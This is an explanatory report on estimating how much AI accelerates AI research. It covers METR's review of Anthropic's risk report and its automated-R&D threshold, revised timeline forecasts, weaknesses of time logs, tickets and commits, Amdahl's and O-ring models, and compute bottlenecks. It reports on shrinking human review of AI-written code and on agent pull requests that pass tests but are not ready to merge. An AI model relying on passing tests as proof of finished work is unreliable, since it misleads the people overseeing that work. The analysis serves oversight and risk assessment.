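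The phrase "fastest sustained rate" matters because progress had sped up before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). An earlier version of Anthropic's policy used 2018 to 2024 as its baseline. Against those slower years, a company could have come close to a doubling without AI doing much of the research. METR's baseline avoids this problem because it runs from March 2024 to October 2025, almost entirely after the change. But the speedup also shows that the pace of progress can nearly double for reasons other than automation.

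In the public version of an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under 2, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it said that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

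A figure of 1.97 is below 2, but by far less than the uncertainty in any such measurement. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe, but concludes that they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra reports that in the same week METR published this review, Anthropic stated in its stock market listing filing that it "may imminently meet" its policy's threshold for accelerated progress.

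METR had criticised Anthropic's evidence in an earlier review. In February, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, based partly on a survey of staff who used Opus 4.6. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because it had too few respondents, overly coarse answer options and poor framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. In a METR survey published in May, the median respondent reported that AI tripled their speed but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2.

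METR's more basic objection was that the February report focused on full automation. AI could greatly speed up research, and so add to the danger, while people still did part of the work. METR accepted the conclusion about Opus 4.6 based on other evidence, including its own tests, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report. It recommended larger surveys with more detailed answers, and measures that would give earlier warning.

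### How forecasters used the estimate

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts within five days of METR's assessment. Lifland and colleagues first calculated that AI alone had sped up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate is an increase of 0.9, and AI's 80% share of that increase is about 0.7. Multiplying the causes instead of adding them gives nearly the same answer, since 2^0.8 is 1.74.

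This was far more than they had expected. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Daniel Kokotajlo's, had given a less than 4% chance of a speedup of at least 1.7 times by November. The model produces many possible futures from different assumptions. They left it unchanged but kept only the futures in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. In the median remaining future, a company would prefer AI researchers to the best human team by February 2027.

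When they also required AI's effect to have been only 1.2 times in May, the date moved later. In most of the futures that reached 1.7, AI's effect grew faster than it seems to have grown in reality. The forecast therefore depends on the history of the acceleration as well as its present size, and the figures for earlier months are even less certain than METR's estimate for October.

The group checked the result with simpler methods. One extended the recent rate at which AI systems have been getting better at choosing experiments, without further acceleration, and gave a date of July or September 2027. Another extended the productivity gains that staff report, and gave mid-2028. After considering these results, everyone who wrote the update settled on 2027 as the likely year. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

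The filtered forecast depends heavily on METR's guess about causes. If AI accounts for half of a doubling instead of 80%, the factor due to AI is about 1.4. If we use the overall factor of 1.4 for all developers instead of 2, and AI still accounts for 80%, the factor due to AI is 1.4^0.8, or about 1.3. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so 1.3 would hardly have been a surprise.

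The simpler extrapolation holds up better, because faster progress brings the date closer whatever causes it. Davidson adds that if progress sped up with little labour from AI, as some sceptics suspect, then research must be yielding more progress for the same effort than they had thought. Davidson also thinks the doubling rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power makes extra labour nearly useless, though such a shortage could still slow research later. Davidson concludes that full automation of AI research is closer than it had seemed, but is less confident than Lifland and colleagues that progress would then keep accelerating.

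### What the pace leaves out

AECI measures performance on tasks with clear instructions and gradable answers. A model can get much better at these tasks without getting much better at deciding what to study, which is why METR limits its estimate to "well-specified tasks". If companies also find these tasks the easiest to train models on, the index will rise faster than the models' usefulness for research.

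The index also becomes less reliable as models approach perfect scores. On a benchmark with 200 questions, going from 90% to 95% means getting ten more right, and raises the odds of a correct answer from 9 to 19. Going from 98% to 99% means getting only two more right, but it raises the odds from 49 to 99, which counts as nearly the same gain in ability in the formula. A couple of faulty questions could create or hide that whole gain. Chan and colleagues note that Opus 4.6 had already saturated all of Anthropic's tests of hacking ability by February. New, harder benchmarks help, but the estimated pace then depends on how well the program has matched the new questions to the old scale.

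METR also studied only one company, which had invited it in. Anthropic could have gained more from AI than its competitors, or it could have been catching up after a slow period. The 1.4 for all developers doesn't show which happened, because METR didn't have the same access to the other laboratories' unreleased models, staff and computing records.

An overall pace also doesn't show which work AI has automated, and future speedups depend on that. Suppose a researcher used to spend 20 hours on coding and 20 on everything else for each experiment, and now spends 1 hour on coding and 20 on the rest. She is nearly twice as fast, but even instantaneous coding would save her only one more hour of the remaining 21. Another researcher might have reached the same speed by cutting each half of the work to about 10 hours, and could still become much faster. An index of model ability would be the same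 for both laboratories, but a good record of their hours would show the difference.

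## Do work records measure how long the work took?

Good records of working hours are rare, and the best public ones predate coding agents. Derek Jones, who analyses software engineering data, writes in his blog Shape of Code that public collections of open-source tickets hold only a handful of recorded times. Two logs from commercial projects are much better. Jones has studied each log with someone who knew how the developers had kept it.

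### Two large time logs

Software in Partnership (SiP), which wrote systems for the Lloyd's of London insurance market, logged 10,266 tasks by 22 developers between 2004 and 2014. Someone estimated the hours for each task in advance, the client approved it, and the developers later entered the hours it took. Jones and Cullum (2019), in *A conversation around the analysis of the SiP effort estimation dataset*, fitted a curve to the results (Cullum had run the company):

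actual hours = 1.1 × (estimated hours)^0.87

Because the exponent is below 1, the actual time rises more slowly than the estimate. A one-hour estimate corresponds to 1.1 hours of work, and a 100-hour estimate to about 60. Developers underestimated tasks shorter than about two hours and overestimated longer ones, which is the opposite of Claude's errors on the Jira tickets.

The curve accounts for just over 70% of the variation, but single tasks could still be far from it. Of the tasks estimated at seven hours, a full working day at SiP, half took between about 4.1 and 9.4 hours.

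The other log, CESAW, holds 61,817 tasks from 45 projects, some of them in avionics. The developers timed themselves with an electronic stopwatch. Jones and Nichols (2021), in *The CESAW dataset*, found a similar curve, in which a one-hour estimate corresponds to about 49 minutes of actual work and a ten-hour estimate to just under six hours. The curve accounts for only 52% of the variation. Since the scatter is this large even with a stopwatch, most of it probably reflects real differences between estimated and actual times, not careless timekeeping. Jones found no sign in either log that developers' estimates became more accurate with practice, so a team that recorded estimates but not actual times can't assume that its experienced staff estimated well.

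People also tend to choose convenient numbers. Six values made up 54% of SiP's estimates. Many were whole days of 7, 14, 21 or 28 hours, while hardly anyone estimated six hours. In the CESAW log, the most common actual time for a task was exactly its estimate. Some developers may have sped up or slowed down to match the estimate, and others may have recorded the estimate as their actual time. Either way, the estimate influenced the recorded time that a researcher would use to check it.

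SiP's program had a timer, but developers forgot to start and stop it so often that they mostly gave up on it and usually entered their hours at the end of the day. The hours had to add up to seven, and the program sent increasingly urgent alerts from 5 p.m. if they didn't. A consistent daily total therefore doesn't show that the hours were divided correctly between tasks. If a developer forgot an hour spent helping a colleague, she still had to reach seven, so she assigned that hour to some other task.

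Timing work with a stopwatch led to different mistakes. About 1% of CESAW tasks have a start date later than their end date. A few stretches of 10, 12 or 15 hours look as if someone forgot to stop the timer until they went home. But only 0.27% of tasks show six hours of continuous work, and Jones treats such cases as background noise.

Over thousands of tasks, most of these errors should cancel out. Nichols, who coached teams in the method, wanted only the high and low estimates to balance. But an estimate of how much work AI could do may depend on a few long tickets, as in the 560-hour example, and one bad recording habit can cause the largest errors in long tickets. One SiP task was estimated at 14 hours and recorded at nearly 113. Cullum explains that the developer used it as a catch-all, charging similar small jobs to it instead of opening new tasks. The record looks like one long, difficult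 task, but an agent might find each of the small jobs easy.

### Tickets record mostly waiting

Most teams have tickets instead of logs like these, and the time between opening and closing a ticket doesn't reliably show how long the work took. *G-Issue* (2026) compares this interval across eight open-source projects. The average was 98 days for Hadoop, a system for processing large amounts of data, and 1,220 days for Spring Framework, a toolkit for building applications. A typical Spring ticket surely doesn't contain twelve times as much work. Every project closed some tickets on the day they opened, while one Spring ticket took more than 5,000 days to close. Developers also reopen some tickets to get more feedback, which lengthens the interval.

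A better method is to measure the time from when someone first marks a ticket "In Progress" to when someone marks it "Resolved". *A Versatile Dataset of Agile Open Source Software Projects* (2022) does this for TAWOS, a collection of 508,963 tickets from 44 projects. This measure leaves out the wait before work begins, but it still includes nights, weekends and interruptions. If Mara had marked her bug "In Progress" on Wednesday afternoon and "Resolved" when her colleague merged the fix, the ticket would show about two days for her three hours of work.

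A ticket's recorded time also includes periods when the engineer is stuck or working on something else. *Impact of AI-Tooling on the Engineering Workspace* (Chretien and Albarran, 2024) gives this as a reason to measure effort by activity, such as comments and commits, as well as by time. Chretien and Albarran work for Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. Among 750 engineers who didn't use Copilot, at four companies, about 34% of a ticket's time passed before the first pull request, and the rest was review. If AI halved the first part and review took as long as before, tickets would take about 17% less time to close. A team that used ticket times to judge a coding assistant would mostly be measuring how quickly colleagues review code.

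The CESAW log records both stopwatch times and calendar dates, and Nichols reports that the two were only weakly correlated. A normal job of five to ten hours took several sessions, often spread over several days. Nichols says he has tried without success to persuade teams that dates are not very useful for measuring effort on small tasks.

Many teams also give tickets story points, which rate a task's size relative to other tasks. *On the Relationship Between Story Points and Development Effort* (Tawosi, Moussa and Sarro, 2022) compared points with development time for 37,440 tickets in TAWOS. The correlation was strong in 7% of the projects, medium in 58% and low in 35%. Many tickets had only an approximate development time, which could explain part of the mismatch, but the results were similar with actual development times. Teams also weren't consistent over the life of a project, so five-point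 tickets from different years may have involved different amounts of work. Points may help a team plan its next few weeks, but they are a poor basis for calculating how many hours AI could save.

### Getting hours from commits

A commit records precisely when someone saved a change, but not when they started working on it. *Do Programmers Work at Night or During the Weekend?* (2018) compared commits at one company with its chat logs. The working day seemed to start only 15 minutes later in the commits than in the chat, so commits are good evidence of when people work, but not of how long they spent on a particular change.

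The simplest way to turn commits into hours is to group them into sessions. *Git hours*, a free program, puts consecutive commits in the same session if the gap between them is below a threshold. Suppose a developer commits at 9:40, 11:00 and 14:30. With a two-hour threshold, her first two commits form a session of 80 minutes, and the last is in a separate session. With a four-hour threshold, all three form one session of four hours and 50 minutes. Both figures leave out any work she did before 9:40, unless the program adds an allowance for it.

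*A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) applies this method to 373 commits from a project in which coding agents did the programming. The total is 106 hours with a two-hour threshold, 137 with three hours and 162 with four. The paper describes the method as insensitive to the exact threshold, but the highest figure is 53% above the lowest.

Wright and Ziegler (2019) built a more sophisticated method in *The standard coder*, using about 500,000 commits by 20,000 developers. Their model learns each developer's habits, such as never working at weekends, and estimates the probability that the developer was coding in each minute. Adding up the probabilities for the minutes between two commits gives the expected coding time.

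Nobody had recorded when the developers were coding, so Wright and Ziegler tested the model on simulated developers whose coding times they knew. For developers with at least 100 commits, the correlation between estimated and true times was 0.69 to 0.75, so the estimates accounted for roughly half of the variation in true times. Real developers are probably harder to predict, because the simulated ones worked from nine to five on weekdays and committed about once for every 25 minutes of coding.

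Lines of code are not a good substitute for time either. Across projects, Wright and Ziegler found only a weak correlation (0.21 to 0.25) between the time developers spent on each commit and the number of lines in it.

Estimates for whole projects can avoid some of these problems, because errors about individuals partly cancel. *Development Effort Estimation in Free/Open Source Software* (2022) used 973 valid survey replies from developers on six projects to find how many commits separate full-time from part-time contributors. For OpenStack, a system for running cloud services, the best dividing line was 12 commits in six months. The method counts a developer with 12 or more commits as six months of work, and one with six commits as three months. If the developer with six commits was working full-time on something difficult, the method misses half of that work.

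The estimated total depends heavily on how many commits a contributor needs to count as full-time. Counting anyone with a single commit as full-time gives 17,400 person-months for OpenStack, while requiring 12 commits gives 8,655. Members of the project thought the lower estimate sounded reasonable. There was no better check, because open-source projects rarely keep time sheets.

Many teams also squash their commits, combining several into one before adding them to the main copy of the code. This makes the history easier to read but removes most of the timestamps. *Estimating Software Contribution Time from Git and GitHub Metadata* (2026), a thesis on dividing software costs within companies, includes a method for taking squashed commits apart.

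### The same task takes different people different times

Even a perfectly accurate time record measures how long a task took one person with particular knowledge. Kwa and colleagues showed how much this knowledge matters by comparing the times of outside contractors and the maintainers of METR's code on four tasks.

| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a plotting step that can't find a file | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 min |
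| Change how a statistical method weights its data | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7 | 93 min |
| The short half of a ticket that contained two jobs | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 min |
| Write simple comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 88 min |

The contractor's work on the statistics task also needed changes before anyone could merge it, so the true gap there is larger.

When hours are used to measure a task's difficulty, the result depends on who did the work. The statistics task took a maintainer four times as long as the comments did, but it took a contractor only 1.2 times as long. The team's own log therefore makes the statistics task look much harder, relative to the comments, than a newcomer would find it.

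The times also don't support using a fixed ratio to convert between the two groups. Contractors took about 6 to 19 times as long, but the difference was always between 64 and 93 minutes. It looks more as if the contractors spent about 80 minutes learning the code and then worked as fast as the other group.

This affects how to apply METR's time horizons to a team's tickets. Dividing a 16-hour horizon by 5.7, the smallest ratio, gives about 2.8 hours of the team's logged time. Subtracting 80 minutes instead gives almost 15 hours. The right answer is probably between the two, because a bigger task usually involves more code to learn, but four short tasks aren't enough to determine where. Another METR task took a maintainer almost four hours, but METR has no contractor's time to compare it with.

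A newcomer's hours aren't an ideal measure of how hard a task is for AI either. The agents in the comparison, which used models from 2024, never fully succeeded at the comments task in about 30 attempts. They knew the project's tools better than the contractors did, but had more trouble taking a large body of code into account. Newer models may do much better, but the hours a person needs still wouldn't show whether a task is hard because of unfamiliar tools or because of the amount of code involved.

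Part of any short task's duration has little to do with its difficulty. METR's staff watched recordings of 50 attempts by contractors. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, the contractors often spent a quarter to three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This may be one reason Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises as task length increases from 2 to 30 minutes.

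### Work that never reaches the log

SiP required its staff to account for every working day, but the CESAW developers used their stopwatches only for planned tasks. Jones and Nichols report that planned tasks normally took up 10 to 20 hours a week. The rest of the week went on activities such as team meetings, support work and filling in the time sheet. When a developer logged more than half the week, Nichols took it as a sign of bad data.

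Nichols estimates that just belonging to a project took about 20% of a person's time. A weekly meeting, for instance, took an hour, plus up to another hour to prepare for it and get back to work afterwards. Someone assigned to two projects therefore had only about a third of their time to work on each, rather than half.

Missing hours reduce the share of a job that AI can be shown to automate. Suppose a log covers 60% of a team's working hours and an agent could do 44% of the logged hours, as in the 560-hour example. The agent could do 0.6 × 0.44, or about 26%, of the job. Removing 26% of someone's work would make her about 1.4 times as fast, compared with about 1.8 times if the agent could do 44% of the whole job. If the log covered 15 hours of a 40-hour week, which is typical of the CESAW teams, the agent's share would be about 17%.

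AI may also help with the missing hours, for example by summarising papers or drafting a project update, but the log contains no evidence about that. Researchers probably leave more of their work out of their logs than the CESAW developers did, since reading papers and arguing about what to try next are a larger part of their job and seldom have a ticket.

Work records also tend to miss abandoned ideas, because version control mostly preserves what worked. A researcher might try five ideas, spend eight hours on each and merge the one that succeeds. The main copy of the code would contain eight hours of work, but the result took her 40. If AI then helps her choose better ideas and she succeeds on the second attempt, the total time falls to 16 hours. The merged code still represents eight hours of work, so a record of it would show no gain.

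Ticket data can have the same bias. Chretien and Albarran included only tickets with at least one commit, which excludes any idea that someone dropped before committing any code. METR's task lengths come from successful attempts, and Kwa and colleagues warn that this probably makes long tasks look shorter than they are. METR's pay scheme added to the bias by rewarding contractors for giving up early and moving on to a task they were more likely to finish.

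A failed experiment can also use a lot of computing time and very little of anyone's attention. Suppose a training run takes 72 hours and a researcher checks it for ten minutes on each of three mornings, or half an hour in total. If she leaves the run listed as her current task, her time sheet may show three eight-hour working days, or 24 hours. An agent that took over the checks would save her half an hour, but someone relying on the time sheet would conclude that it had automated 24 hours of work.

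### Records made with agents

Time logs are generally designed for people who do one thing at a time. A developer using agents can have several tasks under way at once, so the hours logged for each can add up to more than the hours she worked. Suppose Mara spends an hour switching between three agents and types a message to each of them in every ten-minute window. If her team applies METR's window rule to each transcript separately, it will record three hours. If the three tasks would have taken her six hours in total by hand, the time savings factor comes out as 2 when it should be 6. The team can avoid this by counting each window only once across all the transcripts, but it then has to decide how to divide the hour between the three tasks.

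Commit times are even less informative about how long people worked when agents make the commits. The 137 hours in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* are the agents' time, because the agents could run around the clock. The commit log doesn't show how long the people directing them worked, which a researcher would need to know to calculate how much time the agents saved.

People may also find it harder to remember what they did. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes an Anthropic employee who sometimes has "no idea what I've been up to anymore". Such a person can't fill in a reliable time sheet. Old recording habits also persist. A newer log in Jones's Shape of Code, from developers with access to language models, has many round numbers and a peak at eight hours, the length of a working day.

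It is also becoming difficult to tell who did the work in a commit. The OpenStack study was able to identify the bots behind almost a quarter of its commits and remove those commits. But a coding agent running on a developer's own computer can commit under her name. Bodkin and colleagues note that outsiders can find this out only if she discloses it or someone monitors her machine, and otherwise have to guess from the code.

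Bodkin and colleagues searched for traces of AI in pull requests from more than 2,000 public code repositories belonging to AI developers and larger organisations with AI projects. By the second quarter of 2026, 17% of merged pull requests contained such traces, which they describe as a lower bound on AI use. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google say that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Open-source developers may use AI less than these companies do, and the 17% counts pull requests rather than code, but much of the difference is probably AI use that left no trace.

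The growth in output supports the same conclusion. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%, compared with a slightly higher 202% among contributors with traceable AI use. The gap is small partly because the first group includes the second, but probably also because many contributors without traces were using AI. A researcher who compares code with and without traces of AI will therefore tend to underestimate the difference AI makes, because both sides include AI-written code.

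Bodkin and colleagues also found 42 accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, and classified them as "fleet operators" based on volume alone. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of ordinary pull requests without traces of AI, but less than 30% of those from fleet accounts. An account merging 300 pull requests a quarter would pass OpenStack's old threshold for a full-time developer in less than four days, regardless of how many hours the person behind it had worked.

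## Can research be divided into separate tasks?

Even a perfect record of hours wouldn't show how much faster AI makes a research team. To calculate a speed-up, someone has to treat the job as a list of separate tasks, estimate which of them AI can do, and subtract their times from the total. This method, called decomposition, assumes that tasks have natural boundaries, so two people would list much the same ones, and that people can hand tasks over without losing anything. It also assumes that the quality of one task doesn't affect the value of the others, and that there is no work between tasks, such as explaining what is needed or making the pieces fit together.

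### The limit on what automating tasks can save

Suppose AI speeds up a share s of a job's hours by a factor of k. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, the part AI helps with now takes s/k and the rest still takes 1 − s, so

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

This is Amdahl's law, named after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer who argued in 1967 that adding processors speeds up only the parts of a program that can run side by side. However large k gets, the speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − s). In the 560-hour example, the agent could do 44% of the hours, so the team could get through its tickets at most 1/(1 − 0.44) = 1.79 times as fast, even if the agent took no time.

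The speed-up is at most 2 times when AI can do half the hours, 10 times when it can do 90% and 20 times when it can do 95%, so the last few tasks matter far more than the first few. Any work between the tasks lowers the speed-up. In the 560-hour example, checking the agent's results was enough on its own to reduce it to about 1.5 times.

Amdahl's law applies to a fixed list of tasks, whereas Kwa's model lets people do more of whatever AI has sped up. In *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, Cunningham (2026) calculates how much this could matter. If AI makes the tasks that used to fill a tenth of someone's week five times as fast, her output rises by 8.7% when she needs every kind of work in fixed proportions, which is the figure Amdahl's law gives, and by 400% when the faster kind can replace everything else. This range assumes that she divides her time sensibly and that the work is as good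 as before. If AI does a task less well, she may gain less than 8.7%, or nothing.

### Where one task ends and another begins

Anthropic's estimate of economy-wide gains used a government list of tasks that divides the work of computer research scientists into 15 tasks. One is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could cover almost anything they do. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026) proposed a more detailed list for AI companies, with more than sixty tasks in six categories. It rates how far AI has automated each task, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it with little or no human involvement).

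Epoch AI split a task whenever AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different times, and divided work that calls for judgement more finely. The boundaries therefore depend partly on what AI can do now, and the researchers acknowledge that other people could reasonably choose different ones. Where the boundaries fall affects the reported share of tasks that AI has automated. If AI can do five tasks out of ten, the share is 50%. Splitting one of the other five tasks into five smaller ones reduces it to 5 out of 14, or 36%, even though the work is the same.

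Counting hours instead of tasks avoids that problem, but only if each hour belongs to one task. In 2024, Epoch AI interviewed eight AI researchers about their work for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. All of them said engineering and debugging could take a lot of time, and this remained a core part of their work as they became more senior. Six emphasised planning and coming up with hypotheses, which seemed quick by comparison. But Epoch AI couldn't say how long planning took, because it overlapped with designing experiments and reading other people's work.

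If people plan while they debug, they may plan less when they hand the debugging over. Some interviewees thought researchers' need to know the details of their code could limit automation in practice. In the invented bug-fix example, Mara worked out the cause on her walk home, after an hour of reading the code. If an agent had read the code for her, she would have saved the hour but might not have worked out the cause.

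A lot of software work can be divided neatly into separate tasks. For example, Claude made 800 fixes for one class of error at Anthropic. Each was a small repair, and the error rate showed whether the repairs worked. Decomposition is reasonable for jobs like that, but much less reliable for an investigation in which each result changes what the researcher does next.

### When one weak step spoils the rest

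In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer published the O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. It describes work in which every step has to go right. The value of the result depends on the qualities of all the steps multiplied together, so a bad step reduces the value of the good ones. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes David Autor as saying that making one step more reliable also raises the value of improving all the others.

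Suppose an experiment has five steps: choosing the question, preparing the data, writing the code, running it and analysing the results. Each step takes a researcher eight hours, and she gets each right 90% of the time. The chance that she gets all five right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Now suppose AI writes the code, and she spends no time on it.

| Who writes the code | Her hours per experiment | Chance that the experiment is sound | Sound experiments per 40 hours |
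|---|---|---|---|
| The researcher | 40 | 59% | 0.59 |
| AI that is right 90% of the time | 32 | 59% | 0.74 |
| AI that is right 60% of the time | 32 | 39% | 0.49 |
| AI that is right 90% of the time, while she spends the saved hours on the other steps | 40 | 80% | 0.80 |

Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 1.25 in all three cases with AI, because AI removes a fifth of her hours. This figure is correct only when the AI is as reliable as she is and she uses the saved time to run more experiments. With the less reliable AI, she finishes experiments faster but produces 17% fewer sound ones.

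The last row assumes that two more hours on each remaining step reduce her chance of a mistake from 10% to 3%. She then gets 35% more sound experiments from the same week. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, call this the "focus" mechanism. They model a worker with a fixed amount of time who spreads the time a machine saves over the remaining tasks. They conclude that indices that add up the automation risk of separate tasks will overstate how much labour AI displaces, because automating some tasks can make a person's work on the rest more valuable.

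The O-ring model is too pessimistic where people catch mistakes early. If a test shows within a minute that some code doesn't run, the mistake wastes a minute rather than the whole experiment. But many mistakes in machine learning don't stop the program. Mara's bug only made a model worse after a pause, and someone happened to notice. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), which reports interviews with five researchers from leading AI companies, includes an even harder case, in which one of them ran an experiment and realised only after looking at the results that the question was misguided. This researcher thought that avoiding such subtle errors would make research significantly more efficient.

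### Why it matters which tasks are next to each other

A person who uses AI for one step usually has to check the result before starting the next. If AI does several steps in a row, she may need to check only the final result. Demirer, Horton and colleagues build a model of automation around this difference in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026). Their example is a data scientist whose tasks include fetching data, building an analysis and drafting a report.

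Suppose a researcher needs an hour to check anything the AI produces, and the AI tries again whenever she finds a mistake. Each attempt has a 90% chance of success for the data, 80% for the analysis and 90% for the report. If the AI does only the analysis, she spends an average of 1/0.8 = 1.25 hours checking it. If she can do the analysis by hand in an hour, she would save time by doing it herself.

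But suppose AI is already fetching the data and drafting the report. If the researcher does the analysis herself, she spends an hour on it and 1.11 hours checking each of the other two steps, or 3.22 hours in total. If she gives AI all three steps and checks only the report, the average total is 1/(0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9) = 1.54 hours. She should hand over the analysis even though she is better at it than the AI, because doing it herself means an extra check. A list of task times would not show this, because the saving comes from the order of the tasks.

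Under this model, AI use can also change suddenly. Suppose each of the three steps takes an hour by hand and AI has the same chance of success on each. Using AI for a single step never saves time, since the check also takes an hour. Using it for all three saves time once its chance of success on each step passes 69%. At that rate, AI needs about three attempts on average (1/0.69³) to get all three steps right, and each attempt takes an hour to check. At 65% the researcher does all three steps by hand, but at 75% she gives them all to AI and spends an average of 2.4 hours checking. A forecaster could see AI improve steadily at every step for years without saving her any time, then see her start using it for all three at once. Gans and Goldfarb also find that companies may have to automate several tasks together or none.

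All this assumes that the final check takes no longer when AI has done more of the work. That is often false in research, where a report based on the wrong data can read as well as one based on the right data. If she must spend an hour checking each of the three steps, the chain takes 3 × 1.54 = 4.6 hours on average, and she would be better off doing the analysis herself.

Demirer and colleagues tested the model with records of what people use Claude for. The steps that AI performs are next to each other more often than they would be by chance, and AI is more likely to perform a given kind of step when it also performs the neighbouring ones. People use AI for fewer of the steps it is good at when those steps are scattered through a job. A language model generated the order of tasks for most occupations, but the pattern also appeared in business processes that practitioners had ordered themselves.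 These results support the idea that neighbouring tasks affect each other, but they don't measure how much time chains save.

### Code that passes its tests but isn't finished

Anyone who adds up completed tasks also has to decide what counts as complete. To check how far automatic tests can be trusted, METR had an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two of the open-source projects in its early-2025 trial. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. According to METR's *Research Update* (2025), the agent passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of its pull requests and judged that none was ready to merge.

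Four of those 15 had passed the tests. None of the four included adequate tests of its own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting problems. METR's staff estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each one, about a third of the time the original work took.

The agent had therefore completed 38% of the tasks according to the tests and none according to the reviewers. Based on the repair time still needed, it had saved about two thirds of the time on the tasks where its work passed the tests. This figure is the most useful for estimating time savings, but METR calls its repair times very rough, and they may leave out much of the time spent finding faults. Such repairs may help explain why AI slowed down the developers in the trial.

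METR repeated the comparison on a larger scale with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models and 47 human-written ones that the projects had already merged, without knowing which were which. They accepted only 68% of the human-written ones. After adjusting for this, METR estimated that maintainers would reject about half of the AI pull requests that passed the benchmark's tests. Maintainers rejected some for poor style and others because they broke other code or didn't fix the problem.

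The newest model in the comparison dates from September 2025, so current agents probably do better. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a person would normally revise the work after a review. METR thinks better instructions would fix many of the faults. But better AI won't remove the disagreement among reviewers. If maintainers turn down about a third of the human work that their projects once accepted, then when a task is finished, and therefore how long it took, depends partly on the reviewer's opinion.

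### More code than finished software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers as they adopted AI tools, and compared each with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, developers made 180% more commits but worked on only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases, the finished versions that people install. The effect was even more uneven for agents that work alongside the developer, which increased lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%.

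The explanation in the study is that each stage needs human effort as well as the output of the stage before. Someone has to review the code, combine it with other people's and decide when it is ready. The researchers estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the earlier output and that effort, so more of one makes up poorly for a shortage of the other. In their model, even unlimited output from one stage can raise the output of the next by a factor of at most

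(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ−1))

where σ is the elasticity and θ is the percentage by which the later output rises when the earlier output rises by 1%. If θ is 0.5 and σ is 0.25, the limit is 1.26. An infinite supply of free code would then add only 26% to what the next stage produces.

That limit assumes that people don't move the hours they save on coding to the later stages, though Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that in practice people do. Kwa's calculation allows for this shift, so the 0.25 doesn't directly contradict Kwa's argument that the elasticity at Anthropic is probably at least 0.5.

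Releases are also an imperfect measure of what developers achieve. A team that releases a new version every month will show no gain even if each version contains twice as many improvements. The researchers found more new apps in several major marketplaces, but no increase in how much people used them in their first three months. They had no data on software that companies write for themselves, which probably includes most of the code behind AI research. The study is good evidence that extra code can accumulate before later stages, but its 30% isn't an estimate of how much AI speeds up a laboratory.

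### How far computing power limits research

Doing tasks faster does little to help a researcher who is waiting for an experiment to run. How much this limits the value of automation depends on whether researchers can make up for limited computing power by choosing experiments more carefully.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They measured how far the companies shifted from staff to computing power as computing power became cheaper relative to salaries. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means that extra labour could largely make up for missing computing power.

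They then assumed that what matters is the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models. Those experiments became more expensive as the models grew, so cheaper computing power bought fewer of them than it seemed to. The estimate fell to about zero, which would make extra researchers useless without extra experiments. The two opposite answers come from the same 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

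The data can't show which answer is right. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a very different estimate for the same company and year: experiments took 90% of research and development computing power, and final training runs took 10%. The two figures may define research differently. A constant error in the assumed ratio wouldn't affect the estimated elasticity, but a change in the true ratio over the decade would. Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive and suggest that laboratories give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers,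 twice the computing power, or both.

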